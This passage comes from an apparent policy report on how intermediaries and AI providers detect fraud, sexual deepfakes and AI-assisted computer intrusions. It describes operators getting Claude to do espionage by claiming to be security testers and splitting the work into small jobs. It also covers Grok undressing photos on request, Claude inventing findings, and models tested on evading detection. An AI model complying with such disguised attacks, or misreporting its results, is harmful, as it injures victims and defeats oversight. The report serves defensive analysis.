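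Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule for the Payment Systems Regulator, interviewed firms about their response. Firms that had stayed out of the voluntary code reported the largest changes. One said it had added machine-learning models, holds on risky payments, clearer name checks and closer monitoring of incoming money, and that its losses were about 50 per cent below forecast. Because the firm introduced these measures together and made the forecast itself, the result is weak evidence of how well the models worked. Across the 23 firms that supplied data, most of the new activity was monitoring of incoming and outgoing payments. Fewer firms had strengthened their controls on where stolen money goes next, and sending banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of reimbursable claims.

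The average monthly value of scams over Faster Payments, the British system for near-instant bank transfers, was 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to about 35,000. Firms that had started with the highest fraud rates saw the largest reductions, as one would expect if the rule had caused them. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and could not say definitively how large the rule's effect was.

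Frontier found a fall where UK Finance reported a 19 per cent rise, mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the money moves. Frontier also compared only the value of scams that victims had reported within six months, so that recent months would not look artificially good. This leaves out many investment scams. Refundee, a company that represents victims, told Frontier that its investment clients may take as long as 18 months on average to report. The rule may therefore have reduced scams that victims report quickly without reducing those they report late, and many victims who report late could miss the 13-month deadline.

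Estimates of how much victims get back depend on which losses are counted. The regulator, the PSR (2026), reports that banks returned 88 per cent of the money in reimbursable claims during the rule's first 18 months. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that time, of which about 301,500 qualified. Frontier also counted scams over Faster Payments that didn't qualify, and found that the share returned rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The share ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, partly because they record their data differently. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026, which will include proposals to make firms apply the rule more consistently.

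One worry about the rule was that customers would stop being careful if they expected a refund. The PSR has seen no sign of this, and banks rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of care. But only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule, and it couldn't have made the rest less careful.

The rule cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention, administration and disputes. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. UK Finance objects that only banks must repay victims, although 66 per cent of authorised fraud cases begin online. Those cases account for only 32 per cent of the money lost, but banks reasonably argue that they see the fraud late.

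### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI added a category for AI in its 2025 figures, and received 22,364 complaints with information related to AI, with reported losses of $893 million. Reported losses to all internet crime that year were $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
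| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| False technical or customer support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

The 4.3 per cent is not a good estimate of how much fraud involves AI. Victims can report AI only if they notice or suspect it, and a fluent message contains little sign of it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. The category might also include frauds that only advertised AI, such as those selling a nonexistent AI trading program. A bank couldn't report AI use any better, because it sees the transfer but not how the fraudster wrote to the customer. This doesn't weaken the bank's own checks, but it makes it hard to measure how much language models have added to fraud.

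### The video call at Arup

Voice cloning is somewhat easier for victims to recognise afterwards. The FBI describes calls in which scammers use a copy of a relative's voice to beg for help, and victims reported losing more than $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025. Fraudsters can also copy an executive's voice or face to order a payment from company funds.

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call and saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, which the police believed the fraudsters had prepared from existing recordings. The employee sent HK$200 million (about £20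 million) in 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud after contacting head office. The police described the case that February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

The written message had failed to persuade, but the video call succeeded. No intermediary was checking whether the faces on the call were real, so the payment was the last point at which another company could have stopped the fraud. It was hard for Arup's banks to judge, because the person giving the instructions had the authority to give them and a large engineering company often makes large payments. UK Finance gives the same reason why fraudulent invoices are hard to spot in business accounts. The remaining warning signs were the five receiving accounts and the pattern of transfers, but they did not prevent the loss.

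A company can add its own check before the bank's. An employee who receives an unusual order can phone the executive on a number already in the company directory, or the company can require a second person who was not on the call to approve the payment.

Cases as large as Arup's seem to be rare. British firms and individuals lost £5.6 million in 2025 to people posing as a chief executive or other senior manager, less than half the 2024 figure and under a third of what Arup lost in one fraud. There were only 197 cases, but their average loss of about £28,000 was the highest of any authorised scam, and victims got back just 20 per cent of the money. The FBI recorded 135 complaints about business email compromise that mentioned AI. The refund rule would not protect a company like Arup even for a payment within Britain, because it covers only the smallest businesses.

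### When spammers lost their banks

Banks and card networks can also fight fraud by refusing to collect money for the seller. The classic evidence comes from the spam trade of 2010, long before language models. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything a spammer needed to make a sale, from the web address and server to the bank and delivery of the goods. They collected three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites to find out which banks took the card payments.

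Levchenko and colleagues found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the medicines, replica goods and software advertised in the spam they studied. Spammers could replace web addresses and servers much more easily than banks. They could register another address in minutes for a few dollars. To replace a merchant account, they had to find a bank willing to take the business and then spend days or weeks setting up the account. Levchenko and colleagues therefore thought payments were the most promising place to intervene.

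Companies whose products the spammers were copying soon began to make test purchases, identify the seller's bank and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could press the bank to close the account. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed the results over two years in *Priceless*. The closures hurt the sellers badly, especially those who dealt in counterfeit software, and some gave up. Others found new banks and began to screen their customers for investigators, which also turned away some real buyers. The pressure had to continue, because a seller could start again with a new merchant account.

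The method worked without anyone reading the spam, but it relied on customers wanting to pay by card and on investigators being able to find the seller's bank by buying something. Card companies have since put similar pressure on websites that carry sexual images. Sellers of fake bonds are harder to stop this way, because they don't need a merchant account if their victims will pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

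### Instant transfers, foreign accounts and cryptocurrency

Card payments leave time to dispute a purchase, but a British bank transfer usually arrives within seconds. Faster Payments carried £460.9 million of the £576.4 million that British customers lost to authorised fraud in 2025. A money mule can pass the money to a second mule within moments, which helps explain why banks recover so little of it. Delaying every large payment for a day would give banks more time, but honest customers would lose the speed that makes the system useful to them. Frontier found that stronger controls had made some payments slower or more awkward, but it found little evidence that this caused serious harm.

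British banks' shared warnings and the refund rule don't cover transfers abroad. Authorised fraud through international payments rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025, and the number of such payments nearly quadrupled. Firms told Frontier that fraudsters were moving to routes the rule doesn't cover. Nobody knows how much of the increase the rule caused. Frontier estimates that if the rule caused most of it, the cost would be £39 million a year. With that cost, and after allowing for an £18 million benefit from slow scams that victims have yet to report, the rule's overall effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier still thinks the rule probably does more good than harm, because fraud would have grown without it.

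Fraudsters can avoid more of the checks by using cryptocurrency. Suppose Claire persuades the teacher to open an account in her own name at a genuine exchange, buy £18,000 of cryptocurrency and send it to an address that Claire provides. The bank's name check finds a match because the teacher is paying herself, and the receiving account has no history as a mule account. The bank would owe her nothing under the refund rule, so it also has less reason to stop the payment. Frontier could not measure how much fraud has moved this way.

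The American figures suggest how large this gap could be. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says 72 per cent of investment fraud incidents involve cryptocurrency. In complaints that mention AI, cryptocurrency's share of losses is 74 per cent in one table of the FBI's report and 83 per cent in another. Ransomware gangs also collect ransoms in cryptocurrency.

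The exchange can still intervene, since it knows its customer and can see the address she is sending the coins to. Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so investigators can often follow the money, and an exchange can refuse to pay out coins that came from a known scam. But if the fraudster controls the receiving address directly, no bank holds the account and nobody can reverse the transfer. Some victims feed banknotes into cryptocurrency machines instead of using an ordinary exchange. The FBI received 13,460 complaints involving these machines in 2025, with losses of $389 million, about two thirds of them among people aged 60 or over.

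Some fraudsters avoid electronic payment by sending a courier to collect cash or gold from the victim's home. The FBI received about 725 complaints about this in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. The victim's bank may see a large withdrawal or a payment to a gold dealer. It has to ask about the transaction then, because no intermediary will see the handover.

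## Sexual images of real people made with open models

Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate doesn't have to reach a victim or collect money, as a fraudster does, and may keep the picture on his own computer, where no intermediary can check it. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for such images, but mainly proposed limiting their distribution. How much that can achieve depends on whether and where the maker shares the picture.

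| What the maker does with the picture | Who could notice | How |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it on a home computer | Nobody, unless the police search the computer | – |
| Sends it in an encrypted chat | The recipient | By reporting it |
| Posts it for the first time | The platform | A classifier, or a report from somebody who saw it |
| Posts a copy of a picture already reported | The platform | Automatic matching |

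If the maker had used a hosted model, its provider could have refused the request or recorded who made it in all four cases.

### Matching pictures that somebody has reported

A platform can recognise a known picture without keeping a copy of it. Analysts at a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, first confirm that the picture is illegal. Software then turns it into a hash, a short string of digits computed from the picture. Platforms receive a list of these hashes and check the hash of each new upload against it.

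A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is computed from the broad pattern of light and dark, so it stays nearly the same when somebody shrinks the picture or saves it in another format. The platform counts how many digits differ between two perceptual hashes and treats a small number as a match.

The platform has to choose that number carefully. Suppose it uses a simple perceptual hash of 64 binary digits and allows up to eight differences. If unrelated pictures had random hashes, two would match by accident about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. But the platform compares each upload with the whole list, so if the list held a million hashes, about one innocent upload in 3,600 would match something. Real systems use longer hashes, which make accidental matches far rarer.

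Hash matching doesn't catch a newly generated picture, because its hash is on no list until somebody finds the picture and reports it. A second picture of the same woman has to be found and reported too, since a hash identifies a picture and not the person in it. Matching works well on photographs of abuse partly because collectors recirculate the same ones for years, but a model can generate new pictures faster than an analyst can review them.

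Victims can add hashes themselves. Report Remove lets British children confidentially report sexual images of themselves. StopNCII, a service for adults, computes the hash on the victim's own device, so she doesn't have to send the picture to anyone. But she can't do this if she has only heard that a fake exists and doesn't have a copy.

### Classifiers for new pictures

To find child abuse images that nobody has reported before, a platform can run a classifier that estimates whether a picture is sexual and how old the people in it look. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million pictures arrive each day and 1,000 of them are unreported abuse images. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent pictures will produce 950 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. Many of the false flags might be family beach photographs. Staff therefore have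 to check the flagged pictures before anyone calls the police.

Appearance is also a poor guide to whether someone close to 18 is a minor. Few organisations can legally hold the images needed to train such a classifier. The IWF is one of them, and it has worked with technology companies on this for years, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026).

A classifier can't determine whether an adult in a picture agreed to it, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that models have the same limit. A platform can avoid the question by banning all nudity, which isn't an option for a pornography site.

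Neither matching nor classification works on a company's servers if the service encrypts messages end to end. The IWF wants such services to check pictures before users upload them, and thinks they can do this while preserving privacy. Privacy campaigners object that governments could later use the same software to search people's phones for other things.

### When making the picture is the crime

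American federal law on intimate images of adults mainly covers their distribution. The criminal part of the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, prohibits "knowingly publishing" real or synthetic intimate images without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). This prohibition does not apply to a man who makes a fake of a colleague and shows it to nobody.

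Producing sexual images of children is usually a crime in itself. British law forbids making, possessing or distributing them, whether or not they look real. In the United States, prosecutors can use child abuse law if the image shows a real child and obscenity law if it is wholly synthetic. Forty-five states also have their own statutes. One federal district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made material, but not its production. The European Union has no uniform ban, and its member governments have proposed an exemption for personal use.

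South Korea has made it a crime even to possess or view sexually explicit deepfakes, including those of adults. It did so after networks on Telegram in 2024 spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people at more than 200 schools, universities and military units. More than 80 per cent of the people police eventually arrested were teenagers.

Where making the image is a crime, a platform can find the image only after the crime has been committed. The harm can also begin before anyone posts it. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that such material may lower a viewer's inhibitions by making abuse seem normal, and that the anonymity of locally run models makes the material easier to seek out or create. The argument is partly theoretical, but the IWF knows of no evidence that synthetic images keep offenders from doing worse.

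The people in the pictures are often real. The IWF describes a woman in her twenties, whom it calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and offenders have since circulated AI models that reproduce her likeness as a child. Removing old photographs of her doesn't stop offenders from using these models to make new images.

### What the IWF counts

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025.

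That last comparison starts from a low year. The IWF's two-year total of 15,036 implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. The IWF suggests producers may have switched to video after several open video models came out that year. It also warns that its count depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

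The count is probably too low, because analysts record a picture as AI-made only if its source or metadata indicates this. They also can't see what people keep offline or send in encrypted chats. The IWF cites a study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL in which at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries said somebody had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within a year. The study uses a different definition, but the gap is so large that most such pictures must never reach an analyst. In Britain, children made 420 reports of suspected fakes of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that these may include pictures edited without AI.

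Nobody seems to have measured what share of these images comes from open models. Based on what its analysts see, the IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate child abuse images. On the dark web forums they watch, offenders advise each other against hosted models such as Grok Imagine, from Elon Musk's company xAI, because the company might keep records and identify them. Some forums ban members who try hosted models.

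This is unusually direct evidence that a provider's monitoring deters people, but that it mostly displaces those who can run a model themselves. However, the evidence comes from the most careful offenders. A schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate may not know or care where the model runs, and someone could have monitored him.

### Forty-eight hours

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required websites and apps that carry users' content to offer a way to report intimate images published without consent. Platforms must remove the image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule and has announced a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act (FTC, 2026). The civil penalty is $53,088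 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

The penalty gives platforms a reason to act that Meta lacked with scam advertisements. It may also make them too quick to delete, because the Act sets no fine for removing a lawful picture that somebody falsely reported.

The deadline runs from the request, not the upload. Suppose a boy posts a fake of a girl in his year on Friday evening. She hears about it on Monday morning and reports it at once, and the platform removes it on Wednesday morning. The platform has obeyed the law, but the picture has been up for four and a half days. By then most of the school may have seen it, and anyone could have saved a copy or shared it in a private chat. If the boy makes another fake, it isn't an identical copy, so she has to find and report that one too.

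People may also remember an image after it has been removed. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by the IWF, nearly 70 per cent of survivors whose abuse had been recorded said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30 per cent had already been recognised. Those images showed real abuse, but a viewer who mistakes a fake for a photograph will recognise its subject just as easily.

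### Civitai and its card processor

Payment companies can sometimes act earlier than a platform that receives the finished picture. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned sexual images made without consent but hosted custom models of real people, which users could download and misuse at home. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on Civitai, and found that 96 per cent of the models depicted women. People had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times since November 2022.

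People who made pictures at home didn't need to pay anyone, but Civitai needed to accept cards because it sold memberships and an on-site currency. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped users from earning money with likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Its processor was still not satisfied, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May.

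On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including harmless ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners". It also cited the Take It Down Act, signed three days earlier, and the EU's AI Act, so the processor was not the only cause. But Civitai had to finish the removal that week to prepare for the new payment service, while the American law gave platforms another year to comply.

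Users had already begun to archive the models. But Civitai deleted many sooner than they expected, and one archivist complained that "many thousands" could not be saved (Maiberg, 2025, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Maiberg expected the ban to slow the makers of such images only temporarily, since the people who had created the models could upload them elsewhere. He also doubted that Civitai could keep out models of people who aren't famous, because automated systems could not recognise those people.

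Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. By July, users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, one of the most widely used sites for sharing AI models (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Others went to Tensor.Art, a Civitai competitor, which soon announced its own restrictions under pressure from payment processors. If the 5,000 were most of the models still public, Civitai's ban reduced the supply considerably, but nobody has counted the copies on private computers.

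The re-uploaded models' names on Hugging Face did not show what the models were for. But Civitai identified each file by a cryptographic hash, and the Zurich researchers had the hashes of the deleted files. Hugging Face could have used those hashes to block exact copies, much as platforms block known pictures. It seems to have relied on reports instead. When Transformer sent it a list of models that month for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, it removed some and left others. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many more still on the site. By then Britain had passed a law against distributing such tools, but the law was not yet in force.

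The ban hurt people who had done nothing wrong, because it covered satire and family-friendly pictures as well as pornography. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin.

### Open models on a company's servers

Hugging Face also runs models through its Spaces feature, which lets anyone use a tool in a web browser without downloading the model. A company could therefore monitor that use even though the model is open. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan described July findings about Spaces by the research group AI Forensics. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman. Of nearly 500 Spaces, 3 per cent showed signs of checking their output, and none checked users' prompts or pictures.

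AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use, and looked at what people asked for. Sexual requests made up 73 per cent of the total. More than 80 per cent of those, or at least 58 per cent of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7 per cent of the sexual requests, or about one in twenty of all requests, involved a minor. These few test Spaces may not be typical of the site. The researchers could read the requests because they ran the Spaces, and any operator of a Space can read the requests sent to it.

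Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards. It reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible, and Hassan asked it to explain why. Even if platform-wide checks are impossible, the company could require the operators of popular image tools to run their own. People with a capable computer could still make these images at home, but many of those who request them through a website may not have such a computer or know how to run the models on it.

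### Grok changes its rules

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a hosted model built into Musk's social platform X. Around the start of 2026, users asked it to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs posted there, and it often complied in public. In January, while regulators in several countries were making inquiries, X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. Within a week it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes for any user. Reporters soon found that the separate Grok app still made such edits.

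Still, xAI could apply a new rule to every user at once, including those who had misused Grok the day before, whereas Civitai's ban did not remove models that people had already downloaded. But xAI had been able to read every request from the beginning, and X was displaying many of the results. A company with that access can still be as slow to act as Meta was with its advertisers. How much protection is lost when someone runs a model locally therefore depends on which hosted service they would otherwise have used.

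## Computer intrusions carried out with AI

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer or network, usually to steal data, lock it or cause damage. The bond seller needed a messaging service to reach the retired teacher and a bank to take her money, but an intruder can connect directly to the target's computers over the internet. Telecoms companies carry the traffic, but they don't normally check it for attacks, and encryption hides much of its content.

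The nearest equivalent to a spam filter or a payment check is therefore the victim's own defence. An organisation can install software updates that fix security flaws, limit what each employee's account can open so that one stolen password doesn't unlock everything, and monitor its machines and network for signs of a break-in. Gmail's filter protects everyone who uses Gmail, but each organisation has to do this work itself or pay somebody else to do it.

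### Two security teams under the same attack

CISA, the American government's cyber security agency, sometimes tests organisations by attacking them with their permission. In August 2026 it published the results of two such tests, in which its staff used the same methods at the same time against a government services body and a water company. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the security team at one organisation spotted the first malicious program and isolated each infected machine within 20 minutes, in one case within two. The other organisation's team missed the real alarms among thousands of false ones, and nobody responded. The testers read that team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

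The faster team of defenders detected and contained the initial intrusion, but CISA's staff still went on to take control of both networks, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to show what is typical, but the attack was the same in both places, so the difference in response came from the defenders.

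The buried alarms are the false positive problem again, since intrusions are rare compared with ordinary activity on a network.

### Where an intruder still needs other companies

Many intrusions do pass through an intermediary at some point, but the attacker can often find a way round it.

| Step | Company that might notice | How the attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee by email | Email provider | Enter through an unrepaired flaw or with a stolen password |
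| Connecting to the target | Company that rents out the server | Use hijacked computers, or a host that ignores complaints |
| Running a large open-weight model | Company that rents out the graphics cards | Buy the hardware, or use a smaller model |
| Collecting a ransom | Cryptocurrency exchange | Ask for no money |

Email filters can stop some of the phishing that begins an intrusion. But at the government services body, CISA's testers used a web application that still had its default passwords to send phishing emails from an internal address. Those emails got them onto four workstations. A filter that relied on the sender's domain and sending history would have been unlikely to block the emails.

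A company that rents out servers can see that a customer is probing thousands of unrelated networks, but it may not know why, since security researchers scan the internet too. If it closes the account, the attacker can rent another server elsewhere, much as spammers replaced their web addresses. A company that rents out graphics cards has even less evidence. It knows who pays and how much computing they use, but it does not need to read what a customer types into a model.

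Ransom payments look like a more promising place to catch intruders. Ransomware gangs traditionally encrypt a victim's files and sell the key, usually for cryptocurrency, which investigators can sometimes trace to an exchange. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, reports that a growing number of criminals skip the encryption, threaten to publish stolen data instead, and demand more money.

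Either way, the demand comes after the break-in, so an exchange that blocks a hospital's ransom payment leaves the hospital's files locked. A bank that stops the teacher's £18,000 payment, by contrast, prevents the fraud. Blocking ransoms might still make future attacks less profitable, as closing merchant accounts did for spam, but the hospital would bear much of the harm.

Spies and saboteurs don't need a payment. A spy who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never learn of the theft.

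### The espionage campaign Anthropic found

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

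The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People mostly approved the next step. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and test a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person needed five to twenty minutes to decide what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

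Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Each job also looked like routine technical work on its own. The model lacked context, as Narayanan and Kapoor had described for phishing emails. Their exception for account monitoring also applied here, because the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

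The logs contained several signs that the group was using Claude for more than advice. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which indicated that Claude was analysing stolen material. The logs also recorded when the operators stepped in, and Claude kept orderly notes on the passwords it had collected and how far each attack had got.

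Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This was too late to prevent theft from some victims. There was also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations, and banning a Claude account would not remove intruders already inside a network.

### What the victims could see

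Depending on how far the group got, each victim could have seen signs in its own records of somebody probing its systems, logging in with stolen passwords, querying a database, creating a user account or downloading a lot of data. The attackers mostly used standard, publicly available security-testing tools, so antivirus software had little unusual code to recognise. Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim had noticed the intruders before the company contacted them.

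If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, these traces would have remained, but nobody outside the group could have read the instructions or the model's notes. Nobody would have had a list of about 30 targets to warn, either. A chemical manufacturer that found an intruder would not have known that the same intruder was in a bank's network. A security firm that protected both, or a government agency that received reports from both, might have made the connection, but only if both victims had detected the attack and kept good records.

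The group would have given up some capability in return. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best hosted ones in cyber skills. Even Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work, for example, so the operators had to check its results. A weaker model would probably have wasted more of their time.

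Attackers who accept that trade won't appear in a provider's reports. For this reason, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks Anthropic's first year of threat reports probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. Investigators may not be able to fill the gap with evidence from victims. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) explains that an attack is hard to trace to a particular open model because the model's user can disable any watermark and leave the activity unrecorded. By early 2025, sellers on darknet forums were offering a model built for hacking that ran on private servers.

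The safeguards that such attackers avoid have improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyber attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors more of their activity together. By contrast, the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

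### A "marked rise" in attacks

By late 2026, criminals as well as states were using AI for intrusions. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services, and that open-weight models gave attackers more options outside monitored services.

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model operate hacking tools by itself. Developers originally made these frameworks for authorised security testing. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders access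 they could use later.

Artex, the framework that attracted the most attention, was reportedly behind an October intrusion at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the low cost of such attacks largely to widely available frameworks and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

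When a reseller sells unauthorised access to a hosted model, the prompts still reach the provider, which might notice that many unrelated people are using one account. If an attacker runs an open model on a private machine, no provider receives the prompts. It is unclear how many of the attacks used each kind of model, so the rise can't be attributed to open models alone.

According to the NCSC, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, the tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. The agency's sample may overstate how noisy attacks are, because it is less likely to include quiet ones.

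Preventable attacks can still succeed often, because an organisation has to follow good practice everywhere. Suppose each system that an organisation connects to the internet has a 1 per cent chance of containing a known, unrepaired flaw, independently of the others. With n such systems, the chance of at least one opening is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For ten systems this is about 10 per cent, and for 200 it is about 87 per cent. A person trying to break in might once have checked a few of the 200 and moved on, but an automated agent can check them all with little effort. The NCSC says such an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

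### What happened on Zero Energy

The NCSC was describing attacks on organisations that had left a way in open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the newest models against a better-defended network. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from its hardest range, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had not planted a route in for the models to find.

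The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords for it. They were told to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines and received no other help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

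KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. The range had taken five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines ran automated protection software, but no human or AI security team was there to respond. One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

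AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. A real attacker would normally have to get past those machines.

The results therefore show that the models can find their way through a well-built network when nobody is watching, but they don't show whether a good security team would have stopped them. In 15 hours, a team like the faster one in CISA's exercise would have had plenty of time to react to an alarm. An earlier test suggests that the models' ability to break in is improving faster than their ability to hide. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent on evading detection, up from 51 per cent for Sol.

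Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The result on Zero Energy may have differed because of the router mistake, the missing defenders or a different set of targets. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since an attacker could spend more or have a skilled person guide the model. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled person.

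The NCSC cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic government-backed standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, though detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

### How long defenders have

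Both models that solved Zero Energy are hosted. Until an open-weight model can do the same, an attacker who wants that level of skill generally has to use a service that somebody can monitor. Defenders can use the same service to find and repair their own flaws first. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can avoid the monitoring, and defenders will have only the repairs they have already made to protect them.

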